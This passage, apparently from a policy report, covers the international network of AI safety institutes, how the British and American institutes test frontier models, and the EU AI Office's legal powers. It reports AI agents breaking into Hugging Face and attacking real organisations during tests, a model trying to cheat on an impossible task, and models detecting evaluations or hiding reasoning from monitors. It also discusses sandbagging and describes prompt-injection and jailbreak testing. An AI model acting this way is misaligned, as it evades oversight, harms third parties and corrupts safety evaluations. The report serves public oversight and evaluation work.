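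In Seoul, 27 countries and the European Union also said they would develop shared thresholds for severe risks, such as a model that helps people acquire chemical or biological weapons or one that evades human oversight by deceiving people or copying itself. They aimed to have proposals ready for discussion before the Paris summit, according to the UK Government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*. They did not announce any thresholds in Paris. Agreed thresholds would have given an agency a common measure like the IAEA's significant quantity, the approximate amount of nuclear material that might be enough for a bomb.

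The ten countries and the European Union that had discussed testing at Bletchley also signed the *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (UK Government, 2024), which declares a "shared ambition" to form an international network. Its members might share information about models, monitor incidents and build tests together. These activities touch on the first three steps of the scale, but the statement lists them only as things the signatories "may" do.

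### San Francisco, November 2024

The network launched six months later as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Its ten members were Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. Kenya joined without having signed the Seoul statement, and two of the signatories, Germany and Italy, were not members. The United States was the first chair. Gina Raimondo, the US commerce secretary, told the meeting that advancing AI as quickly as possible "just because we can" was not smart, TIME reported.

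In its mission statement, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) described itself as a forum for technical expertise and chose four areas of work. Its members would carry out research, develop common testing practices, agree on how to interpret test results, and help countries with less expertise take part. They qualified their plans in all four areas with "as appropriate" or "where appropriate". The network works by consent on the second and third steps of the scale. No member has to share a result, and the network has no staff who could demand one.

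The members brought some early work with them, listed in a fact sheet from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2024). They agreed on six qualities that risk assessments should have, including transparency and reproducibility. Governments and charities promised more than $11 million for research on the risks of AI-generated images, text and sound, a total that counts only the first year of a four-year Korean pledge. American, British and Singaporean experts had also run a trial test on Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. Anyone could download that model, so the testers did not need Meta to give them access, as they would have needed a developer to do for a model kept on its own servers.

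The institutes in the network differed a good deal, and some did not exist yet. Kenya and Australia had not said whether they would set one up. The table shows where the others stood in 2024. It draws on *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024), from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, and *The global AI safety institute network, explained*, from the Centre for Future Generations.

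| Institute | Parent body | Money | Legal position |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | Department for Science, Innovation and Technology | About £50 million a year | Part of a ministry, with no power to regulate |
| United States | NIST, in the Department of Commerce | $10 million for 2024–25 | Office within a standards agency, with no law of its own |
| Japan | Information-technology Promotion Agency | Unclear | Part of a public agency, with no power to regulate |
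| Singapore | Digital Trust Centre, at Nanyang Technological University | S$50 million (US$37 million) to set up the centre in 2022 | University research centre |
| South Korea | Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute | Few details announced | Part of a state-funded research body |
| Canada | Federal government | C$50 million over five years | Still being set up |
| France | Two public research bodies, Inria and LNE | Unclear | Joint evaluation programme, not yet an official safety institute |
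| EU AI Office | European Commission | €46.5 million to set up | Regulator that enforces the EU's AI Act |

The established institutes each employed about 20 to 30 people, mostly technical experts, and CSIS expected the AI Office's safety unit to reach about 50. The British institute's budget was about $65 million a year, the largest in the network and more than six times the American institute's. Because nearly all the leading developers are American, its testing depended mainly on the goodwill of foreign companies.

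Only the EU AI Office can reach the upper steps of the scale, and its powers come from European law, not from the network. The Centre for Future Generations doubted that one office could do both testing and enforcement well, since companies may be less open with testers who can also punish them. It also found the office slow. More than 104 days after its launch, the AI Office had neither a head for its safety unit nor a chief scientist. The British institute had published a progress report after 81 days, and its recruits by then had more than 50 years' combined experience at leading AI companies.

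CSIS was more hopeful about institutes without legal powers. It compared them to the US road safety agency, which crash-tests new cars and awards them up to five stars. Manufacturers take part willingly because buyers look at the stars, and CSIS thought a good test result could also become a selling point for AI models. Ratings can change what companies do, but the road safety agency can also set compulsory standards and order recalls, so manufacturers know that a serious enough defect will lead to more than a lower rating. Car buyers also bear much of the risk of a crash themselves, while the victims of a cyberattack or an engineered disease are mostly people who never chose the AI model.

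### Paris, February 2025

France called its meeting the AI Action Summit, and "action" mainly meant getting people to adopt AI. Bletchley had been limited to about 100 participants. More than 1,000 people from over 100 countries came to Paris, where President Emmanuel Macron announced over €109 billion of investment in France, according to CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit*. Safety largely disappeared from the official documents, although researchers and campaigners discussed it at side events. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called the summit a "missed opportunity".

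About 60 countries, including China, signed a short declaration on making AI inclusive and sustainable. They agreed to start a platform for public-interest AI and a set of observatories to study AI's effects on jobs. The observatories would gather information only about labour markets, so the declaration does not belong on a scale of power over developers.

The United States and Britain refused to sign the declaration. The BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration* quotes a British spokesperson as saying that the text lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and did not deal with the harder questions about national security. The Bletchley Declaration, issued at a summit Britain hosted, had not been much clearer about governance. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, found it hard to tell exactly what the government disagreed with.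 The prime minister's office denied that it was following Washington.

The Law Gazette noted that the American government gave no formal reason. CSIS reported that the government disliked the emphasis on multilateral cooperation and the references to diversity and the environment. Vice President JD Vance told the summit that too much regulation could "kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off". Three months earlier, Raimondo had warned an international audience against going as fast as possible. The network's founding documents had not changed since then, but its chair now answered to a government with nearly the opposite view.

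### "Safety" drops out of the names

Three days after the Paris summit ended, the British technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed his country's institute the AI Security Institute. He said it would concentrate on serious dangers such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse images, and would not work on bias or freedom of speech. A new team would work with the Home Office, the interior ministry, to study criminal misuse. In the UK Government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, Kyle also said the institute's work "won't change". The institute's chair, Ian Hogarth, said it had focused on security from the start.

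In a letter to a parliamentary committee ten days later, Kyle (2025) wrote that risks might come from the models themselves as well as from people who misuse them. So loss of control, the concern most often associated with the word "safety", stayed on the institute's list of concerns. He also told the institute to take a leading role in testing models from any country.

Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a New York research group critical of the industry, saw a different danger. In *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition*, Khlaaf (2025) warned that "superficial scrutiny" in the name of security could clear systems for military use before they were ready. Khlaaf wanted evaluations kept separate from industry partnerships. The government's announcement gave some grounds for this worry, since it included a new agreement with Anthropic, whose models the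 government would also be testing, to use AI in public services and promote economic growth.

On 3 June 2025, Howard Lutnick, the new commerce secretary, turned the US institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), he complained that censorship and regulation had long been used "under the guise of national security" and said such standards would no longer limit innovators. It is hard to see which limits he meant, because the institute had worked through voluntary agreements and could not forbid anything.

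CAISI stayed within NIST and kept much of the old programme, including voluntary agreements with developers and tests of models for dangers in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry. It would also compare American systems with those of adversaries, search foreign systems for hidden backdoors, and guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology abroad. That last task puts it in an odd position within the network, because another member, the EU AI Office, regulates the companies CAISI is supposed to protect.

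Observers disagreed about how much had changed. *Renaming US AI Safety Institute about priorities not semantics* (Carvao, 2025) described a shift from reducing long-term risks towards speed and global competition. *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, MacKenzie's statement for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, described the institute's core mission as continuing under a new name. The list of tasks partly supports both views, as it suggests that testing continued but its purpose changed.

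The centre's later troubles had more to do with its weak legal footing. A cabinet secretary had changed the American institute's mandate with a press release, whereas the IAEA's member states would have to amend a treaty to change that agency's mandate. In October 2024, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and other companies asked Congress to give the institute a basis in law. A House committee did not advance a bill to do so, and to authorise funding, until June 2026, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The next month CAISI's director, Chris Fall, resigned after three months in the job, according to Stanciuc's *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months* (2026). By November 2026 the centre had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research, and its staff were reporting to the White House, according to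 ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026).

The network was the last to drop "safety" from its name, becoming the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science after its members met in San Diego in December 2025. Britain became Network Coordinator, and the ten members stayed the same. The UK Government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* attributed the change to the group's long-term priorities and the pace of AI development. Hersey and Yoo (2025) reported in *Global AI safety network latest to drop ‘safety’ from name* that a draft document they had seen called it a "re-focus".

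The new name sounds less ambitious but is arguably more accurate. Measurement and evaluation were most of what the members had agreed to do in San Francisco, and they had never claimed the power to make anyone's model safe. The name also suits both the American member, which objects to foreign regulation, and the European member, which enforces regulation, because both need reliable tests.

### China and the shared report

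China has taken part in almost everything except the network of safety institutes. It endorsed the Bletchley and Paris declarations. It sent officials, academics and companies to Seoul but did not sign the statement on shared thresholds. Three Chinese developers, Zhipu, 01.AI and MiniMax, accepted the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, but none had published a framework when METR made its early list. Around the time of the Paris summit, China announced a counterpart to the safety institutes, which CSIS described as working somewhat differently from the British and American ones.

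China's absence matters more than any other country's would. Miller's imaginary president, Stafford and Trager's two players and Baker's inspectors all face the problem of how rival powers can trust each other's word about AI. The network's members are mostly allies and already share intelligence or trade rules. Its American and British members can test a Chinese model that anyone can download, as they did with Llama, but they have no arrangement for examining one that its developer keeps private. Chinese testers are in the same position with American models.

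All the countries at Bletchley, including China, agreed to back an independent report on what frontier AI can do and what risks it carries, and Britain commissioned Bengio to lead it, according to the UK Government's *“State of the Science” Report to Understand Capabilities and Risks* (2023). An interim version came out before the Seoul summit. The first full edition, the *International AI Safety Report*, had more than a hundred contributors and came out a week before the Paris summit.

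The report resembles the Commission on Frontier AI that Ho and colleagues had proposed, and the IPCC-like body that Afina and Lewis preferred to an inspectorate. Bengio's team assesses research for governments but cannot order a company to hand over unpublished test results, so it covers only part of the first step. The report's advantage is that governments outside the network can use it too. An agency's members would need some agreement on the facts before they could set thresholds, and a report that both the United States and China had agreed to support is a more promising start than one produced by either country alone.

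The first edition had little visible effect on the leaders who gathered in Paris a week later, though at least one minister, Kyle, cited it in his letter to Parliament.

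## What the institutes test and what their tests can show

The British and American institutes can examine a private model only if its developer agrees. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it considered too powerful for general release. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested how well the model could attack computer networks and published the results in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*.

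### One test, from access to publication

AISI tests Anthropic's models as part of a continuing collaboration, in which it has also examined versions that Anthropic had not yet released. More is public about the terms of the American agreements. Anthropic and OpenAI signed theirs in August 2024, and CAISI, the American institute, later renegotiated them to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI enters security testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI*. Google, Microsoft and xAI signed agreements in May 2026.

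NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* explains that the agreements let CAISI test models before and after release. Evaluators from other parts of the government may take part, and some of the work can happen in classified settings. Developers often supply versions with weaker safeguards or none, because an ordinary version might refuse to write an attack program, which would hide whether it was able to write one. By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations.

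Neither NIST's announcement nor AISI's account of the Mythos test states how long the testers had access, so outsiders cannot judge what the testers had to leave out.

AISI gave Mythos Preview two kinds of task. One was the capture-the-flag challenge, in which the model has to find a weakness in a computer system and exploit it to retrieve a hidden "flag", which makes success easy to check. AISI sorts these challenges into four levels, from "technical non-expert" to "expert". At the top two levels, each model had about five attempts per task, with up to 50 million tokens (words or parts of words) per attempt. Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time at the expert level, where no model had completed a task before April 2025.

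A real attack combines many such skills, so AISI also built a simulated company network called "The Last Ones". An attacker has to complete 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking full control of it. The human baseline is 20 hours, which is AISI's estimate of how long a person would take, not a measured time.

The testers gave Mythos Preview access to the network, told it to attack, and let it use up to 100 million tokens per attempt. It was the first model to take over the whole network, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts, and it completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

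With only ten attempts, three successes would be compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65% (the 95% confidence interval), assuming each attempt had the same chance of success. Someone who can try repeatedly needs to succeed only once. At a true rate of 30%, the chance of at least one success in five attempts is 1 − 0.7⁵, or 83%.

But the simulated network had no defenders, and the model was not penalised for setting off alarms. AISI therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended business networks once given access. AISI could not say whether the model would get through good defences.

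A failed test is harder to interpret, and it doesn't prove a lasting limit. In April, Mythos Preview did not complete a second simulation, "Cooling Tower", which involves the kind of technology that controls industrial equipment. But it got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network, so the test showed little about its skill with industrial systems. AISI also expected the model to score higher with more tokens. By May, a newer version of Mythos Preview had completed Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts and The Last Ones in 6 of 10, according to *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026).

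AISI published the success rates and token limits from its tests, along with the weaknesses of its simulations. It advised organisations to install updates, control access to their systems and keep proper logs. It did not advise Anthropic on whether to release the model. In the American agreements, NIST describes the effect of sharing information with developers as "voluntary product improvements".

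The public may learn the results only after a model is released. The US and UK institutes first published parallel tests of one model on 19 November 2024, according to MLex's *US and UK AI Safety Institutes’ first 'joint' test results* (2024). The model was an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic had released in October.

### Results over time

Tests are more informative when an institute repeats them on many models. By the end of 2025, AISI had studied more than 30 advanced systems over two years. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* (D'Cruz, Pearson and colleagues, 2025) summarizes the findings.

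One measure is how long AISI's staff need to find a universal jailbreak, a single technique that defeats a model's safeguards across the board. This time rose from minutes to several hours between one generation of models and the next, roughly a 40-fold increase, according to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. AISI's testers could still get round the safeguards of every system they tried. The need for a few hours of expert work might stop a casual user but not a determined group, and whoever finds a universal jailbreak can share it. The government said the report was not meant to recommend policy.

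AISI also estimates the longest cyber task a model can complete with 80% reliability, measured by how long the task would take a person. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had lowered its estimate of the doubling time to 4.7 months, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*.

Doubling every 8 months: 2^(12 ÷ 8) ≈ 2.8 times longer after a year

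Doubling every 4.7 months: 2^(12 ÷ 4.7) ≈ 5.9 times longer after a year

Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded even the faster trend, although two models are too few to show whether the trend itself has changed. AISI expects that simulations without defenders will soon be too easy to distinguish between the best models, and it plans to add active monitoring and automatic responses to attacks.

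### The network's joint tests

Governments can use one another's test results only if different testers get similar results from the same model. The international network had published three joint exercises on this problem by November 2026.

| Date | Models | Tasks | Who ran the models |
|---|---|---|---|
| October–November 2024 | Llama 3.1 405B | School mathematics, reading comprehension and questions in 14 languages | United States, Britain and Singapore |
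| February 2025 | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 | Harmful requests and jailbreaks in ten languages | Singapore; Japan and Australia each repeated one language |
| July 2025 | Four models under code letters | Fraud and data leaks in nine languages; cyberattack challenges | Singapore, France and South Korea for fraud and leaks; Britain, Australia and the EU AI Office for cyberattacks |

The 2024 pilot used easy, well-known tests because it was meant to compare the testers. Singapore AISI's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) reports that the American team scored Llama at 96.4% on school mathematics and the Singaporean team scored it at 89.9%, although both had shown it the same eight worked examples. The teams exchanged code and records and found that their programs extracted the final answer in different ways and allowed the model different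 amounts of text for its reasoning. After the correction, Singapore's score rose to 96.2%.

The reading test produced a wider gap, though no team had made a mistake. Britain measured 73.3%, Singapore 77.5% and the United States 82.7%. The American team had let the model reason step by step and had spent extra time improving its instructions. If a treaty required special precautions for any model that scored above 80% on some dangerous skill, gaps like these would mean that the same model needed the precautions in one country but not in the other two. The shared risk thresholds that governments promised in Seoul would therefore also need shared test instructions.

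Singapore, Japan and Britain led the second exercise, according to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025). Members translated more than 6,000 prompts from English, covering privacy, violent and non-violent crime, intellectual property and jailbreaks. Another language model judged whether each answer was acceptable, and people who knew the language checked its judgments. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) found that safeguards were generally a little weaker outside English, usually by no more than 10 to 15%, and that protection against jailbreaks was weakest.

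In Cantonese, Malay, Mandarin, Telugu and Kiswahili, the models sometimes began with a warning and then gave part of the harmful instructions anyway, which made these failures easy to miss. Vij and colleagues concluded that people still had to check the automatic judge's verdicts, especially on such mixed answers. They ran the tests once per language and had few human reviewers for most languages.

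The third exercise tested agents, which are models that can use software tools to carry out a task in several steps. Singapore led the work on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain led the work on cyberattacks. The tools in the fraud and leaks tests were imitations, so a mistake could not send anyone's real money or data away. Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *International Joint Testing Exercise*, describe three situations:

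- The user asks for something harmful, such as a fake passport. The agent passes if it refuses.
- The user asks for something harmless, but a file contains a hidden instruction to send private data or money to a stranger. The agent passes if the hidden instruction fails.
- The user asks for something harmless but leaves out a detail or overlooks a risk, such as a password in a text that the agent is supposed to post. The agent passes if it does the job safely or asks for clarification.

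The agents passed only about 40% of the time in English. AISI's *International joint testing exercise* put the pass rate in each model's best language at about 57% for one model and 35% for the other. The best rates in the earlier exercise, which tested only conversation, were about 99%, though the comparison is rough because the models and topics differed. Agents also failed if they refused a harmless task or could not use the tools, so the low pass rates reflect incompetence as well as unsafe behavior.

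The automatic judges also did worse with agents. One disagreed with the human reviewers in about 23% of cases and the other in about 28%, and in most languages they were more lenient than the reviewers. An institute that relied on them alone would pass too many unsafe agents.

In the cyberattack tests, faults in the test computers affected 13% to 40% of the tasks that the agents failed, so the scores may have been too low. Raising the token limit per attempt from 2.5 million to 5 million produced almost no extra successes. AISI warned that this might not hold for better models, and within a year it no longer did. In April 2026, Mythos Preview was still improving as it approached 100 million tokens.

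The United States took no part in the third exercise, although most of the leading developers are American. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) examined what each member did in all three exercises. The institutes in charge also ran the models and built the tools for analysing the results. Kenya contributed ten fraud tasks to the third exercise, but Singapore ran and scored them. Neither Kenya nor Canada is documented as having run a model in any exercise, so national income alone does not explain which members ran models.

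The automatic judges in the third exercise were least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. Kenya's staff were well placed to spot the Kiswahili errors but did not control the scoring. Adan and colleagues could not tell from the records whether Kenya had chosen its role. To repeat the test on next year's models, Kenya will need a developer's permission and a way to run them.

Members also test together in smaller groups. South Korea and Singapore examined how agents handle sensitive data during routine office work (Werner, 2026, *Korea and Singapore Test AI Agents for Data Leakage*). The agents sometimes leaked data even though nobody was trying to trick them.

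### The guidance from Seoul

In July 2026 the network met in Seoul alongside a machine learning conference and completed its first guidance on best practice, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). It is for outside evaluators who assess models for governments and businesses, as the Australian government's *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models* (2026) explains. It covers tests that a program can score without a person judging each answer. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) summarises its advice, which roughly follows the order of a test:

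1. Decide what the test is meant to find out, and choose tasks that fit.
2. Keep the model's settings and the scoring rules comparable with those of other tests.
3. Keep improving the instructions and other conditions until the result reflects what the model can do.
4. Keep full records, and look for faults in the test itself.

This advice addresses the pilot's problems with reading answers and writing instructions. But it is voluntary, so it belongs on the third step of the five-step scale, setting standards. It also deals mainly with a kind of test that the members already understood fairly well. They plan to turn next to agents, where automatic scoring was least trustworthy in their own experiments.

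In ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, the Canadian institute asked evaluators to publish enough for others to understand and trust their results. According to AISI's summary, the advice made an exception for dangerous material, such as questions about chemical weapons or working jailbreaks. Keeping questions secret also stops developers from training on them and making the scores meaningless. But outsiders then cannot repeat the tests that matter most for public safety.

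The French institute advised evaluators with little time or money to first identify the decision a test will inform and what result would change it. When an institute tests a model before release, the developer makes that decision.

### Late access and incidents

Apollo Research (2026), a company that tests models for deceptive behaviour, noted that several developers had voluntarily given some outside organisations access to models before release. A developer that dislikes the results can refuse the next request, unless the law requires access.

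Apollo's main criticism, made in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), is that outside evaluators have often received only the final version of a model, shortly before the public did. By then the developer's own staff may have used earlier versions for months. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI agents under evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Apollo said the problem had arisen much earlier in development, so no test of the final version could have caught it. A model that is never released might also sabotage its successor inside the company.

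Apollo wants evaluators to work inside the companies with the same access as employees. It has a commercial interest in this arrangement, which it has begun to adopt itself, but the argument about timing doesn't depend on who does the work. AISI has tried to narrow the gap by simulating safety research inside a company and testing whether pre-release versions of Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.7 would sabotage it. This allows earlier testing, though only on simulated work.

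Developers run into the same limits, even though they have much better access to their models. Before Anthropic let its staff use Mythos Preview widely as an agent, it introduced a 24-hour review of the model's behaviour. The most worrying behaviour appeared only later, when the company monitored the model in use, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*. The institute still considers tests before release necessary, but it wants developers to rely more on gradual release, live monitoring and repeated decisions about whether to keep a model running.

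After security incidents involving its later models, including Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic admitted that its pre-release checks had shown no sign of such severe misalignment (behaviour that conflicts with what the developer intended).

Tests can also cause harm, because a realistic test of a cyberattack needs realistic tools. In August 2026 AISI disclosed that agents in one of its cyber tests had gone well beyond their task and used their internet access to act against real people. It paused its riskiest cyber tests until it had tightened internet access, redesigned some of its work and begun watching the tests as they ran. On 1 October, in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), it announced that it could resume most of its testing.

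A model may also cheat, which makes its score too high. AISI once accidentally set up a cyber test that was impossible to solve. The model being tested ran code on an outside internet service to try to reach AISI's own testing systems, which set off a security alert but did no damage. AISI uses a monitor to look for cheating but treats the number of cases found as a minimum. Anthropic has since added a deliberately unsolvable task of the same kind to its pre-release tests.

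### When a model suspects a test

A model that recognises a test might behave well only during the test. In 2011, Shulman and Armstrong worried about tests that would mislead if a model later grew stronger, but this problem can arise even if the model never does.

AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reported on this. In one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as intended. The figure comes from 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on AISI's findings, which adds that Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading it. OpenAI found that its agents wrote down much less of their reasoning once they knew a monitor was watching.

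If a model considered that it might be in a test, that doesn't prove it behaved differently as a result. A cautious model might treat every situation as a possible test and behave equally well in all of them. But a model that misbehaved only when it saw no sign of being observed would give testers the same good results.

Suppose the 96% figure applied to 1,000 runs, and that the model always behaved well when it suspected a test. Only 40 runs would then show how it behaved when it suspected nothing. If it had a 1% chance of misbehaving in each such run, the chance of seeing no misbehaviour in all 40 would be 0.99⁴⁰, or 67%. With 1,000 such runs, that chance would be less than one in 10,000. The numbers are invented apart from the 96%, but they illustrate why running more tests of the same kind may add little.

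The problem is greater for tests of a model's behaviour than for tests of its abilities. A model that takes over a simulated network has the skill to do so, whether or not it detects that the network is fake. A low score is weaker evidence that a model lacks an ability, because the model could be deliberately hiding it, which researchers call sandbagging.

*Evaluation Awareness*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, points out that much of what researchers know about sandbagging comes from reading models' written reasoning. Developers have also used models to help fix the systems that test them, so a model with bad aims could in theory tamper with its own tests.

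The written reasoning is becoming less dependable. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026), the technical study behind AISI's report, found that many of the properties that let people monitor AI systems were weakening, some faster than expected. AISI still considers monitoring useful, particularly when a harmful act would be hard to hide or would take a long chain of reasoning.

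### Whether testing changes a release

Defenders of the institutes reply that developers use the results to fix faults. In September 2025, for example, OpenAI said that CAISI had found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent that could have let an attacker take control of a user's session. The company fixed them within one business day. The government's test clearly made the product safer, although OpenAI had already launched the agent that July.

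The 40-fold increase in the time needed for a jailbreak supports the same conclusion. AISI works with companies on their safeguards, and the UK government mentioned this work when it announced the improvement. But the companies have their own safety teams and commercial reasons to prevent misuse, so nobody can say how much of the improvement came from AISI.

It is much harder to find a release that a government test delayed or stopped. Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview on its own judgement, and AISI published its results after the announcement. Some of the models CAISI had tested by May 2026 were still unreleased, but NIST did not say why. A developer might have held one back because of a test result, for commercial reasons, or because the model was not finished. Since developers receive findings in private, a test could have delayed a release without the public hearing of it.

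## What regulators can legally compel

The EU's AI Act gives the EU AI Office powers over developers that the other institutes in the network lack. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* ranks them among the most far-reaching that any government has claimed over frontier AI. Other governments can demand reports, and a few can order a company to suspend a service, but even fewer can require a company to let them test its models.

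### The European rules for the largest models

The AI Act has rules for all general-purpose models and stricter ones for those with "systemic risk", which roughly means the power to cause harm on a large scale. Article 51 presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, according to the text reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with AI risk. At the speeds in the earlier example, 10,000 H100 chips would pass that threshold in about 29 days.

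The Commission can change the threshold, and it may have to. If progress continues at the rate Ho and colleagues reported, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today could be matched in two years by one that takes 10²⁵, and soon afterwards by one below the threshold.

A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model meets or will meet the threshold. According to activeMind.legal's *Article 55*, it must also test the model, including through simulated attacks, "assess and mitigate" systemic risks, protect the model and its hardware against intruders, and report serious incidents "without undue delay". Systemic risks include chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, as the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) explains.

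A voluntary code of practice sets out how companies can meet their legal duties. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI signed it. Meta refused, so it has to show another way that it meets those duties. The code gives signatories two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach and ten for a death.

Regulators still rely heavily on what developers choose to disclose. In November 2026, several campaign groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell complained to EU leaders that the most demanding duties depend on companies' own declarations. They wanted the EU to be able to check claims about computing power and test results (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

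### From a request for documents to a recall

When the AI Office doubts a declaration, it prefers to start with informal talks, which the European Commission calls its "first tool of choice". If the talks fail, it can formally demand documents and information.

Under Article 92 of the Act, the AI Office may also evaluate a model itself, a power that the British and American institutes lack. The current text, set out in the European Commission's *Article 92*, requires the Office to consult a board of member states first. The Office may evaluate a model only if the documents were not enough to judge whether the developer is obeying the law, or if the model may pose a systemic risk. A panel of independent scientists can also raise an alert that prompts an evaluation.

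The rules for these evaluations entered into force on 10 August 2026. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) allows the European Commission to require access to a model's weights (the parameters set during training), its source code and the machines that run it. Testers may demand every level of access that the developer's own employees have. They can also make the developer switch off any logging that would reveal what they are testing. Outside experts may carry out the evaluations, but the Commission must consider any contracts they have had with developers over at least the previous year.

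This goes much further than a voluntary test. It comes close to verification, the fourth step of the five-step scale, because the testers can look beyond what the developer has prepared for them. They still rely on the developer to hand over the right model, and the rules for general-purpose models give them no express right to enter a building and look for other models.

After an evaluation that raises serious concern, the European Commission can ask a developer to reduce the risk. Under the Commission's *Article 93*, it can also ask a developer to restrict the sale of a model, withdraw it or recall it. These are formally requests, but a developer that ignores one can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission's *Article 101* sets the same maximum for refusing access to a model or giving false or incomplete information. A recall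 would work best for a model that runs only on its developer's servers.

### What Brussels has used so far

All these powers have applied since 2 August 2026, although developers of models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. An amending law in July, known as the Digital Omnibus, postponed other parts of the Act but not the enforcement of the rules for general-purpose models. The rules for high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants, will now start in December 2027, and those for systems built into regulated products in August 2028, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026).

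The amendments also gave the AI Office sole charge of most AI systems, such as chatbots, that a company builds on its own model. For those systems, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) refers to inspections on company premises and to penalties that grow until the company complies. These powers may not cover a dangerous model that a company keeps for its own researchers, since there may be no public chatbot to inspect.

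The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler). *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* (Mills, 2026) gives the date as 1 September and reports more than 30 recipients. On 11 September, after OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a Commission spokesman told reporters that it could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases. Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, thought this was the first time the Commission had publicly raised the possibility of a recall in connection with actual incidents.

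OpenAI and Anthropic, one of whose models had attacked three outside organisations during testing, voluntarily gave the AI Office documents. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reported in October that the AI Office had found them insufficient and sent formal requests. The Commission later asked how many incidents had occurred, whether they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since. On 6 December 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that formal proceedings might open that month or in January. A spokesperson said the Commission had so far "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies.

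So the AI Office has used its weakest formal power, and it has announced no compulsory evaluation, recall or fine under these rules. It may also have trouble using its stronger powers in these two cases, because the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for "research, development or prototyping" before they reach the market. Both break-ins happened during tests, so lawyers doubt that the Act covers them. However, Article 55 requires developers to reduce risks that may stem from "the development" of a model as well as from its sale and use. That wording would mean little if the Act covered nothing before a model's release. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the break-ins could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research, according to Stanciuc's report. If the lawyers are right, the EU's strongest powers begin too late to cover the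 internal use that worried Apollo Research.

The office also needs people who can do the testing. Shortly before its powers took effect, 40 of its 140 staff worked on safety, according to Pisonero Hernández in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, announced a plan to expand Europe's capacity to evaluate models, especially in cybersecurity. In *Remarks by Executive Vice-President Virkkunen on the Action plan on Cybersecurity*, she said she hoped to have it working by 2027.

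### Reporting laws in California and New York

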